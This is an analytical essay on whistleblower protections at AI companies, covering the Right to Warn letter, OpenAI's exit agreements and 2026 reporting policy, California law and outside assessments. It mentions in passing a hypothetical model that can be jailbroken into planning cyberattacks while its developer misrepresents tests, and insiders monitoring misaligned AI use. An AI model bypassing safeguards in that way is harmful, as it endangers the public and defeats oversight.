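Insiders also overlook some risks. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models, and that independent testers find things they miss. Employees are probably most useful as witnesses to how a company behaves, such as whether it cut a test short or ignored the result.

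The claim about weak disclosure duties was largely right in June 2024, when the main safety commitments were voluntary. Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. He thought it was well drafted, but if the team carrying it out did not get enough time to do the work properly, its members could complain only to OpenAI, and the public would not find out. Disclosure duties have grown since then, notably under the European Union's AI Act, but they are unlikely to remove the need for insiders to speak. American securities markets have had detailed disclosure rules for decades, yet the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

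Confidentiality agreements are one of several pressures that keep insiders quiet. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put them first among the forces that discourage researchers from criticising AI companies. She also named the companies' informal powers, such as being less keen to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues, and researchers' own wish to remain neutral experts. The four principles would do little about these last two.

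Even if all the premises are true, they support telling someone outside the company, not necessarily the public. A regulator with technical expertise could receive the same information and keep it secret. The signatories more or less conceded this by asking people to use the anonymous process first, so their case for going public depended on there being no such regulator.

It also seems odd that the letter asks companies for promises after arguing that nobody can rely on them to act voluntarily. Saunders answered that the principles showed what he wanted from both laws and company policies, and that in the meantime employees and the public could see whether a company was respecting the principles. Bullock and Arnold explain that promises were not enough because they left the law unchanged. Even after OpenAI pledged not to enforce the worst of its exit terms, it and every other AI company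 remained legally free to propose similar ones later.

### Dangerous but legal

The legal premise has held up best. California is home to many of the largest AI companies, and its general whistleblower statute protects only people who report violations of the law. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a bit of jailbreaking (bypassing its safeguards), can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires them.

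An enterprising prosecutor might find a crime in the company's conduct after a disaster. Until then, it is very uncertain whether the company has broken any law, so an employee fired for warning about the danger may have no legal remedy.

The public misrepresentation weakens this example because some state laws protect employees who report fraud or deceptive practices, as two whistleblower lawyers note in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). An employee who exposed false claims about safety tests might therefore have a case. The gap in protection is clearer if the company releases the same model and says nothing about the tests. Bommasani and colleagues gave another example without deception, where a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. That may be risky and a breach of the company's rules, but it may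 not break any law.

In other fields, US law already protects some people who warn of dangers, even when no one has broken a law. It covers federal employees who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers and railroad workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions. Railroads must therefore already accept what the signatories asked of AI companies, at least when the report goes to an authority. California's SB 53 now protects some warnings about catastrophic risk at the largest AI developers, and a bill in Congress would cover a wider range of dangers.

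### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on the day the letter came out. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The spokesperson also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and company safety leaders (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). OpenAI also said that it had released all former employees from their non-disparagement agreements (Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection*, 2024). This claim was broader than its memo, which had made an exception for mutual agreements. Google declined to comment.

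The reply largely met the request about criticism, most of which OpenAI had already granted in May, but only partly met the one about anonymous reporting. The hotline had existed since April and the committee for about a week, and OpenAI mentioned no independent organisation that would hear concerns. One of Saunders's examples of a bad system was a phone line to a single director who could identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. OpenAI's statement gave too little detail to show how far its hotline differed from that. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

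OpenAI did not agree to let staff publish confidential information. It said discussion must not jeopardise the security of its technology and that disclosures could help "bad actors" and damage America's lead in AI.

### Secrets, mistakes and trust

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made this objection more fully in public posts addressed to the signatories. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he thought disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies could be dangerous, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to do it. In his view, the signatories should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential information.

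"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, because employees would have had to try other processes first. But Achiam had found a real weakness, since an employee could always judge those processes inadequate. His alternative has a worse problem because it would have given former OpenAI employees almost nothing that the May memo had not.

The harm a disclosure does depends on what it reveals. Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which can include anything a company has not made public. If managers openly said in meetings that they did not care whether their AI made fair decisions, that would be confidential but would not help anyone build a rival model. Even so, he wrote that the last-resort promise covered all confidential information related to a concern, which would include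 trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who favour protecting whistleblowers, warned that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees give important technical secrets to competitors.

National security raises a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues thought that companies could publish general facts about risks without undermining security, but that people should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after notifying those who could fix them. A researcher could therefore say that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons had failed, but it would be reckless to explain how to defeat them. Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls makes the company less convincing when it argues for secrecy, but weak security doesn't justify publishing information a thief might want.

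Employees can also be wrong, or know only part of the story. Kokotajlo told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. He said some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group's charges felt so thin. Another possible explanation is that the signatories had little to reveal.

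That June, readers could not tell whether Kokotajlo or Microsoft was right. A regulator able to request the test records and the board's minutes could probably have found out quickly. That is a good reason to take such claims to a regulator before a newspaper, and it supports the signatories' request for a process that reached a regulator. Lessig compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools. Schools tolerate some false alarms, but each one does much less harm than wrongly accusing a company in public.

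Achiam also worried about trust between colleagues. He wrote that staff at the leading companies had long been free to talk in public about AI destroying humanity, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to share that information too, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there had included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will tolerate a colleague who objects inside the company, but they might feel differently about one who could take the discussion to a reporter.

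Mowshowitz made this distinction too. He thought anyone who believed a launch was seriously unsafe should try to stop it internally, and that breaking confidentiality needed a much stronger justification. He considered the first three principles uncontroversial, but thought the promise about confidential information went too far and that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate. In an extreme case, he wrote, people should break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. This would keep disclosures rare, but the public would hear only from people willing to ruin themselves, and Kokotajlo was unusual in being ready to give up his equity.

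Saunders and Ziegler had a better defence of the promise, that it would pressure companies. They wanted a confidential process that people would use, and companies had little reason to build one unless they faced consequences for failing to. If the process worked, nobody would need to go public.

In August 2024, two of the signatories, Saunders and Kokotajlo, supported a narrower proposal. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* praised the California bill SB 1047 for striking "a careful balance" by protecting only disclosures to government officials and letting companies redact sensitive information from their published safety plans. They had not dropped the original request, since Saunders attached the full text of the Right to Warn letter to his Senate testimony in September. But their support for the bill suggests that they wanted to be able to go public mainly as a substitute for a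 government office that would listen. Saunders asked the senators for "a clear point of contact" in government and legal protection for those who used it.

### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that month and asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, who thought fears of AGI were overblown. Lessig, Brundage and Toner were among the draft's reviewers. The final report, published in June 2025, neither supported nor opposed any particular bill.

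Bommasani and colleagues mentioned the letter in one sentence, as an example of employees seeking to disclose information that companies had not chosen to share, but they took its legal argument seriously. They noted that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law, and suggested that policymakers consider covering more activities, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting of risks from cybersecurity. An employee who honestly reported a danger would then not have to show that the company had acted illegally. They also asked whether to protect contractors, which would improve accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels.

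On secrecy, the report was closer to SB 1047 than to the letter's last resort. It recommended clear procedures for reporting safely, partly to prevent people from revealing trade secrets or misusing what they knew, and suggested that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government if the government could keep it secure. According to AIWI, SB 53, which became law that September, built on the report's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left out how to enforce whistleblower protections and how they should interact with non-disclosure agreements, although the letter's signatories said those agreements were stopping them from speaking.

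## Four views of what the episodes achieved

Some people who followed these events think the reforms will last, while others think OpenAI gave way only while it was under pressure. OpenAI maintains that concerns belong in internal and government channels and that its secrets must be protected. A fourth group doubts that resigning was a good way to bring about change. Many people hold parts of several views. For example, Kokotajlo applauded OpenAI for promising to change its exit terms, but in the same post he called it "concerning" that the company had "only course-corrected under public pressure".

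### The case that the change will last

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees' vested equity, no leading AI company had published a whistleblowing policy, and no American state had a whistleblower law written for AI workers. By January 2026, OpenAI had given up that threat, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published policies, and California had such a law, SB 53, in force.

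These changes look durable because each would have to be reversed separately and in public. OpenAI would have to put the clause back into exit papers that reporters now know to ask about, and withdraw a policy it has advertised. Only legislators or a court could remove the state law. Competition may also help. The Information noted that OpenAI's publication of its revised policy could put pressure on other AI companies to follow. Companies also have selfish reasons to keep such policies. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, said that good internal reporting systems catch problems early and make staff more loyal.

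Few people seem to hold this view in full. Hilton wrote that OpenAI deserved credit for retracting the clause, but added that employees might still fear being fired and sued. Piper, who had exposed the agreements, was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted", according to posts that Mowshowitz collected. About half a dozen former employees had told her they were released, and she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not heard from OpenAI, apart from those with mutual agreements. She did not predict how OpenAI would treat future critics. OpenAI comes closest to the full view, since it says its policy protects employees' rights to raise concerns.

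### The case that only the pressure worked

Koch has argued most persistently for the opposite reading. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that OpenAI "backed down in the face of media coverage" while the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. If press coverage made OpenAI back down, the next person to speak up will be safe only if reporters take an interest.

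The argument depends on the difference between a company's promise and a legal right. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that a company's internal policy is legally enforceable only if it explicitly says so and the employment contract does not disclaim it. American technology companies usually employ people at will and reserve full discretion to management. If OpenAI dismissed an employee in breach of its own policy, the employee might therefore have no claim under it and would need a statute that covered the case.

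Koch (2026) also argues that people are still being punished. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch wrote for Fortune with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, cites OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, two days after the company's president signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The article accuses OpenAI of policing its safety researchers more strictly than its own conduct, and argues that a company left to regulate itself will disclose only what suits it.

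AIWI's doubts are more credible because it also praises OpenAI. It calls the company's January 2026 policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, and credits OpenAI with "important and significant progress". In the same assessment, it advises insiders to get a lawyer before reporting anything serious and not to rely on company commitments alone, which is consistent with its praise because the best policy in an industry can still leave the people who use it exposed.

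AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weak evidence that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. Most whistleblowers tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if the risk were the same.

### OpenAI's case for channels and confidentiality

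In a statement accompanying the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished "between raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets". Staff may raise concerns with their managers, the compliance or legal teams, or government agencies, or anonymously through a hotline. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. OpenAI justifies this restriction by the importance of its technology to national security. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI says it expects people to use "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible".

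There are good reasons for this view. Publishing a secret cannot be undone, while a mistaken report to a regulator can be corrected privately. A company also cannot know in advance which employees have good judgement, so a rule that lets careful employees publish will also let careless ones. Achiam's objection to the Right to Warn letter rested on similar grounds. OpenAI applied its distinction between concerns and secrets in October 2026, when it said the three dismissed researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three deny acting outside their jobs.

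But the position only works if the approved channels are safe and lead to someone competent. The agencies OpenAI names in its statement are the federal bodies for labour relations, employment discrimination and securities, plus the California attorney general's office. The three federal bodies are poor places to report that a model is dangerous but legal. Reporting inside the company first can also leave an employee without some legal protection. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who followed OpenAI's advice and began with a good-faith conversation would not yet have that protection.

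The companies' lobbying is also somewhat at odds with this position. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. A company that wants concerns to go to the government should welcome a law protecting people who take them there, though it could still object to a badly drafted one. And according to Transformer, no individual AI company openly opposed SB 53, and Anthropic supported it.

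### Exit and voice

These three arguments are about how freely insiders can speak. The fourth is about whether the people who resigned in 2024 gave up more influence than they gained.

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard terms for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on an organisation if losing people hurts it, as when a shop loses customers. But the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave. Hirschman's original example was the Nigerian state railway. When lorries began to compete with it, the most demanding customers moved their goods by road. The railway lost its best critics, and because it could fall back on public money, their leaving put little pressure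 on it.

OpenAI's safety staff resembled those customers, because their departure did not reduce sales of ChatGPT but did remove people who would have argued for more caution. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had shrunk by nearly half. That decline reflects a loss of voice inside the company as much as a protest against it. Platformer described a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter that makes this loss worse. A company hires idealists to build safeguards and gradually stops funding their work. Once team members speak out, it eliminates the team in a reorganisation and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

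Employees can still influence OpenAI by threatening to leave if enough of them do it together. In November 2023 most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. The safety researchers had no such leverage because they were few and left separately.

Hirschman also described cases in which leaving becomes a form of voice. If an organisation's failures affect everyone, a member who resigns cannot escape them and so has a reason to keep fighting from outside. This fits a researcher who fears that AGI could destroy humanity, since resigning from OpenAI gives no protection from what OpenAI builds. Kokotajlo and Leike both combined exit with voice. OpenAI's old exit agreements were aimed at this combination, because they let people leave but could cost them money for what they said afterwards.

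A public exit can also encourage the people who stay to speak out, so exit does not always reduce voice within an organisation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, important staff who still worked there publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A few weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a rebellion within their own companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown in the same days also contributed.

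### Working inside AI companies to make them safer

Effective altruists had a particular interest in this question because some of them had encouraged safety-minded people to work at AI companies. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of the movement, thinks some safety roles there are among the most useful jobs available. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), updated after the OpenAI departures, says insiders get better access to models, computing power and colleagues. The overall verdict is "it's complicated", since most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems. It suggests that an employee might become part of the organisation's "conscience", but warns that complaining, whistleblowing or resigning will often make no difference and could backfire. It also advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

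Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considers what ten employees who worry about misaligned AI could do at a reckless company that mostly doesn't. They have little political capital, so every safety measure they propose must need few resources and cause their colleagues almost no trouble. They could still gather evidence of danger, monitor how the company uses its own models, and do alignment research.

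The debate that followed, in *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, was partly about computing power. Shlegeris had suggested that the ten might get 3% of the company's supply. A critic estimated about 0.3%, because the ten would be only 1% of a research staff of a thousand and the company would value their work less than other people's, but thought that was enough for useful research. The more serious objection was that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work. If that is right, the group could do research but would struggle to make the company safer whenever doing so slowed anyone down.

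One participant, who had spoken to many people after they left AI companies, said most had found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. This person usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff. That advice makes sense if each remaining person can still get something done, but Leike left because he thought his team no longer could.

The harshest critics think nobody should have joined. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells employees who hope to influence their company that they are "deluded" and should quit (Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*). *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay advising engineers not to work at frontier AI companies, examines the idea of keeping people inside to sound the alarm, and finds three problems with it:

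- Companies will keep the most alarming information for senior staff, so a new recruit probably won't see it.
- A whistleblower gets "one shot". Even if the law prevents dismissal, the company can move that person away from sensitive work, so insiders may save their one warning until it is too late.
- There may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders, even if the danger is obvious to experts.

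The second point is the most damaging to the strategy, because it makes waiting seem sensible to each insider at every stage. It applies less to someone like Kokotajlo, who kept writing about AI after leaving, although their knowledge of the company goes out of date.

80,000 Hours now presents departures as partly beneficial. Its *What should you do next?* tells employees of AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write the influential *AI 2027* report, and Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. It also mentions current employees whose objections to OpenAI's political activities led to clarifications and commitments from the company. These examples were chosen because they were successes, and they don't show what the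 same people would have achieved by staying or by never joining.

Whether a public exit counts as success depends on why the person joined. If the aim was to steer OpenAI, Leike's departure was a failure, whatever good his posts did. But if the aim was to learn how AI companies work and tell others, leaving may be when the strategy succeeds. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant thought it better to have more safety-conscious people at OpenAI than fewer. Another replied that those who quit had surely considered this, which made their decision "quite alarming". On this argument, a resignation is informative because the person gives up something valuable by leaving. However, the public learns little unless the person is free to explain why they left.

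Miles Brundage's later career points to a mechanism that requires less sacrifice from employees. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Brundage had founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of the leading AI companies. Unlike a resignation, an audit can be repeated every year, and auditors can examine confidential evidence without publishing it. But a company can refuse or restrict a voluntary audit, and auditors learn more if staff feel free to answer their questions. Koch and colleagues want Congress to pass binding protections for whistleblowers. Audits and legal protection would each make the other more useful, and neither would require anyone to resign.

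### Three tests of lasting change

The word "protection" can mean anything from a sentence on a website to a court order giving someone their job back, so it helps to separate three tests:

1. **A rule exists.** It must be written down, be in force, and cover both the person speaking and the kind of danger they want to report.
2. **It can be enforced.** Someone other than the company must be able to make the company comply or compensate the person it harmed.
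3. **People have used it safely.** There must be people who relied on the rule and kept their job, their equity and their ordinary work.

OpenAI's release of former employees from the ban on criticism passes the first test. Whether it passes the second is doubtful. Beth Barnes pointed out that OpenAI told her of the release by email, while her original agreement said that only a document signed by both sides could change that agreement. The release arguably passes the third test, since many former employees have criticised OpenAI and it is not publicly known to have taken back vested equity from any of them.

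The third test is the hardest to apply. When a reporting system works, the company fixes the problem and outsiders may never hear about it, so public cases will overrepresent the failures. A dismissal after a complaint does not prove retaliation, because the employer may have had another reason. Koch has asked companies for "Level 2 transparency", which means publishing figures on how often people use internal channels and how the cases end. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer reported on it in late 2025. Without such figures, few hotline calls could mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to call.

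The four views part company on these questions of fact:

- **Company rules.** Can OpenAI's staff hold it to its policy, or could managers ignore the policy when it became inconvenient?
- **The law.** Does any statute protect an employee who warns of a serious danger when the company has done nothing illegal?
- **Treatment of those who speak.** Have people raised concerns through the approved channels and kept their jobs, and did OpenAI punish others for what they said or for mishandling secrets?
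- **Public knowledge and conduct.** Did the departures and disclosures tell the public things it would not otherwise have learned, and did OpenAI behave differently as a result?

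## Whether OpenAI's own rules now protect people who speak up

An OpenAI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can now report it anonymously, and the company has promised in writing not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. OpenAI formally investigates alleged misconduct and aims to keep to a timetable, but it reviews safety concerns without a formal investigation or a deadline. In most of the world, staff who take confidential evidence to the press can still face discipline.

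### From a hotline to a 13-page policy

The oldest of these protections is the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024, the month before the Vox articles and the scandal over exit agreements. It let employees who would rather not go to a manager, HR, Compliance or Legal report anonymously, 24 hours a day.

That October OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy, in which it promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded, and forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The policy listed AI safety among the reportable problems, but only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. If an employee objected to a launch that broke no rule, OpenAI treated the objection as a concern about a business decision and referred it to the team responsible for the subject, which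 would often have been the team whose decision the employee was questioning. Legal was one of the main places to report, and Transformer pointed out that the same lawyers would have to defend the company if the complaint turned into a dispute.

OpenAI replaced this document on 12 January 2026. The biggest change for safety staff is a new category, the "AI Safety Concern", which covers any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI (2026) gives examples such as weak safeguards against a known misuse, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's abilities. The company's procedures therefore now cover dangers that involve no lawbreaking, the kind that most worried the Right to Warn signatories.

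The new definition of retaliation is also broader and includes subtle treatment, such as repeatedly isolating someone who spoke up. It reasonably excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably describe the punishment as one of those.

OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly forbids staff to seek out people who report anonymously. Instead, OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. A technical barrier is harder to break than a rule, but only the old rule addressed the risk that a reader could guess the writer from a report's contents, since few people may know enough to write a detailed report about a particular model.

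### What happens to a safety concern

Suppose a researcher believes that a team cut short its tests of whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Under the 2026 policy, the concern would go through these steps:

1. OpenAI encourages the researcher to raise it in ordinary work discussions, because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. The researcher can also go straight to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.
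2. Compliance reviews the report with "relevant subject matter experts". OpenAI does not specify whether they come from inside or outside the company.
3. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information.
4. If they are satisfied, they can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and leave it there. Otherwise they may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body) or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".
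5. Compliance tells the researcher when the review has ended. It shares the outcome only "to the extent appropriate".

In step 3, the reviewers only have to decide whether the proper people judged the model safe enough, not whether it is. If those people knew about the shortened tests and launched the model anyway, the review could end with nothing changed. Leike's 2024 complaint about computing power would probably have ended this way, because leaders with the authority to decide had heard his team's requests and refused them.

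A concern that gets further may still not reach anyone independent of management. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power that experts urged the company to remove in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's regular review of AI companies. The Safety and Security Committee is a better place to send a concern, since it belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety across the whole company. But Compliance decides whether a concern reaches the committee. OpenAI told the Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, yet the policy does not list the board among its suggested places to raise a concern.

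### Why misconduct gets more attention

If the same researcher accused a colleague of fraud, OpenAI would aim to acknowledge the report within two business days. It would check the investigators for conflicts of interest, gather documents, interview people and try to find out whether anyone had broken the law or company policy. It would normally send an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it might also contact the person who complained 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone had punished them.

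OpenAI makes none of these commitments for safety concerns, and says its review of them is not "a formal investigation". There is a fair reason to treat safety concerns differently. An investigator can establish whether someone took a bribe, but competent researchers may disagree about whether the same test results justify a launch. Treating every such disagreement as an accusation would make people defensive and might discourage colleagues from talking openly. But this doesn't explain the missing deadlines. OpenAI could promise to acknowledge a safety concern within two days and answer it within 30 without accusing anyone, and an answer is of little use if the model has already launched.

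The categories also overlap. Failing to comply with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety concern, but intentionally violating a company policy on AI safety is misconduct. A researcher with evidence that the team deliberately shortened its tests, in breach of the framework, would therefore do better to report misconduct. That would bring an investigation and a timetable, but it would also mean accusing colleagues of deliberate wrongdoing.

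### What staff may tell outsiders

OpenAI asks staff to use internal channels first but does not require it. Staff are "always free" to report to an outside authority without telling the company, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate for reports made in good faith. The 2024 policy already allowed reports to agencies that enforce the law. The new policy adds Congress and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

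These are all government bodies that can enforce laws or are legally authorised to receive reports. A government institute that only tests AI models might not qualify, and a private research group would not. OpenAI may be opening another route, this one to independent experts. In November 2026 it brought in METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols for this work cover discussions with employees, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

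OpenAI treats talking to the press differently, listing unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. It also counts taking company documents outside its systems as theft, unless the law protects the person who took them. A researcher can therefore tell a senator about a failed test, but may need a lawyer to find out whether they can hand over the report. OpenAI also expects staff to report misconduct, so they can use the Integrity Line to report a colleague for leaking.

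The company has described these rules more generously elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute asked whether it protects people who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest answer available, but its attached note mentioned only government agencies. A researcher who relied on that answer and gave confidential test results to a journalist would be committing what the policy calls misconduct. This distinction is central to the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

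In EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, it accepts that the law may also protect staff who go public. This applies if an internal or official report has not brought appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This protection is close to the last-resort promise in the Right to Warn letter, but it comes from European law rather than a decision by OpenAI. It covers possible breaches of EU law, so it might not help someone warning about a danger that is legal.

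| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI offers in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, and no interference with earned equity | The policy does not mention either. OpenAI dealt with them in its 2024 memo, and says it now has non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements | Mostly, but outside the policy |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | An anonymous line run by Compliance, which decides what reaches the board. Staff may contact regulators themselves. No independent organisation has a role in the policy | Partly |
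| Support for open criticism, including in public, if trade secrets stay protected | Protection for good-faith debate inside the company, but no promise about public criticism | Partly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes fail | Media leaks are misconduct, with a limited exception under EU law | No, outside the EU |

The letter's signatories wanted these freedoms for both current and former employees. When the Institute asked OpenAI whom its policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI did not select former employees. The policy's definition of "OpenAI Personnel" does not mention them either, though its EU appendix does. Seven of the letter's eleven OpenAI signatories had already left the company, so outside Europe the policy would not clearly protect most of them.

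### AIWI's evaluation

The most detailed outside assessment comes from AIWI. It evaluated the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal reporting and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and compared OpenAI's claims with survey data from the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer in San Francisco. AIWI shared its findings with OpenAI's leaders. In January 2026, it checked the new policy against those findings and judged that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

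Those figures make the policy look slightly better than it is, at least for someone reporting a safety concern. The three critical improvements were a central role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to people who file reports. AIWI thought the new role for Compliance only partly addressed its worry about the legal team's conflict of interest, and the new category only partly addressed its complaint that the policy's scope was confusing. It was more enthusiastic about the deadlines, but did not mention that OpenAI applies them only to misconduct.

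Most of the remaining gaps concern who controls the process. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal team, HR and senior executives. OpenAI describes no appeal and no way for a dissatisfied reporter to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Its promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity more widely appears only in its EU appendix. OpenAI has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep its discussions with lawyers out of court. An employee who sued for retaliation might then be unable to see what managers and lawyers had said about the original report. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate still lacks the binding language that would let an employee enforce it.

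AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy omitted several of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates for people who report. It acknowledged that the company might meet some of these requirements in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what OpenAI has written down. AIWI thought well-informed insiders might avoid the channel for this reason.

The assessment was a preliminary one, and AIWI promised a comprehensive evaluation to follow. None seems to have appeared by December 2026.

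### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

For more than a year, OpenAI was the only leading AI company with a public whistleblowing policy. Around the end of 2025, Anthropic published one for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous abilities in its models. Google, Meta and xAI still keep their main policies private. In Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it did so because the policy "Only applies to xAI employees". This explains little, because outsiders want to read such policies to judge how well they protect those employees.

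The Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good system, using public documents and the company's survey answers. The table compares its latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Is its policy public? | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on breaches of its safety framework. It also has a broader internal policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
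| Google | No, only a code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google ranks above OpenAI here even though it hasn't published its policy, because the Institute gives credit for what companies say about documents outsiders cannot read. AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive, but it was comparing public commitments. I would not rely much on the order of the top three.

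The Institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although the policy describes this as a feature of the Integrity Line. Full marks would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's.

The Institute had better grounds for another of OpenAI's low scores. It gave OpenAI 2 out of 10 for protecting people who report that a company has deceived regulators, outside testers or the public, while Anthropic, Google and Meta each got 10. OpenAI's survey answer supports the low score, since the company did not select misleading communications as something its policy explicitly covers. Saunders's 2024 testimony partly raised this kind of concern, describing a gap between what OpenAI said publicly about security and what its engineers knew.

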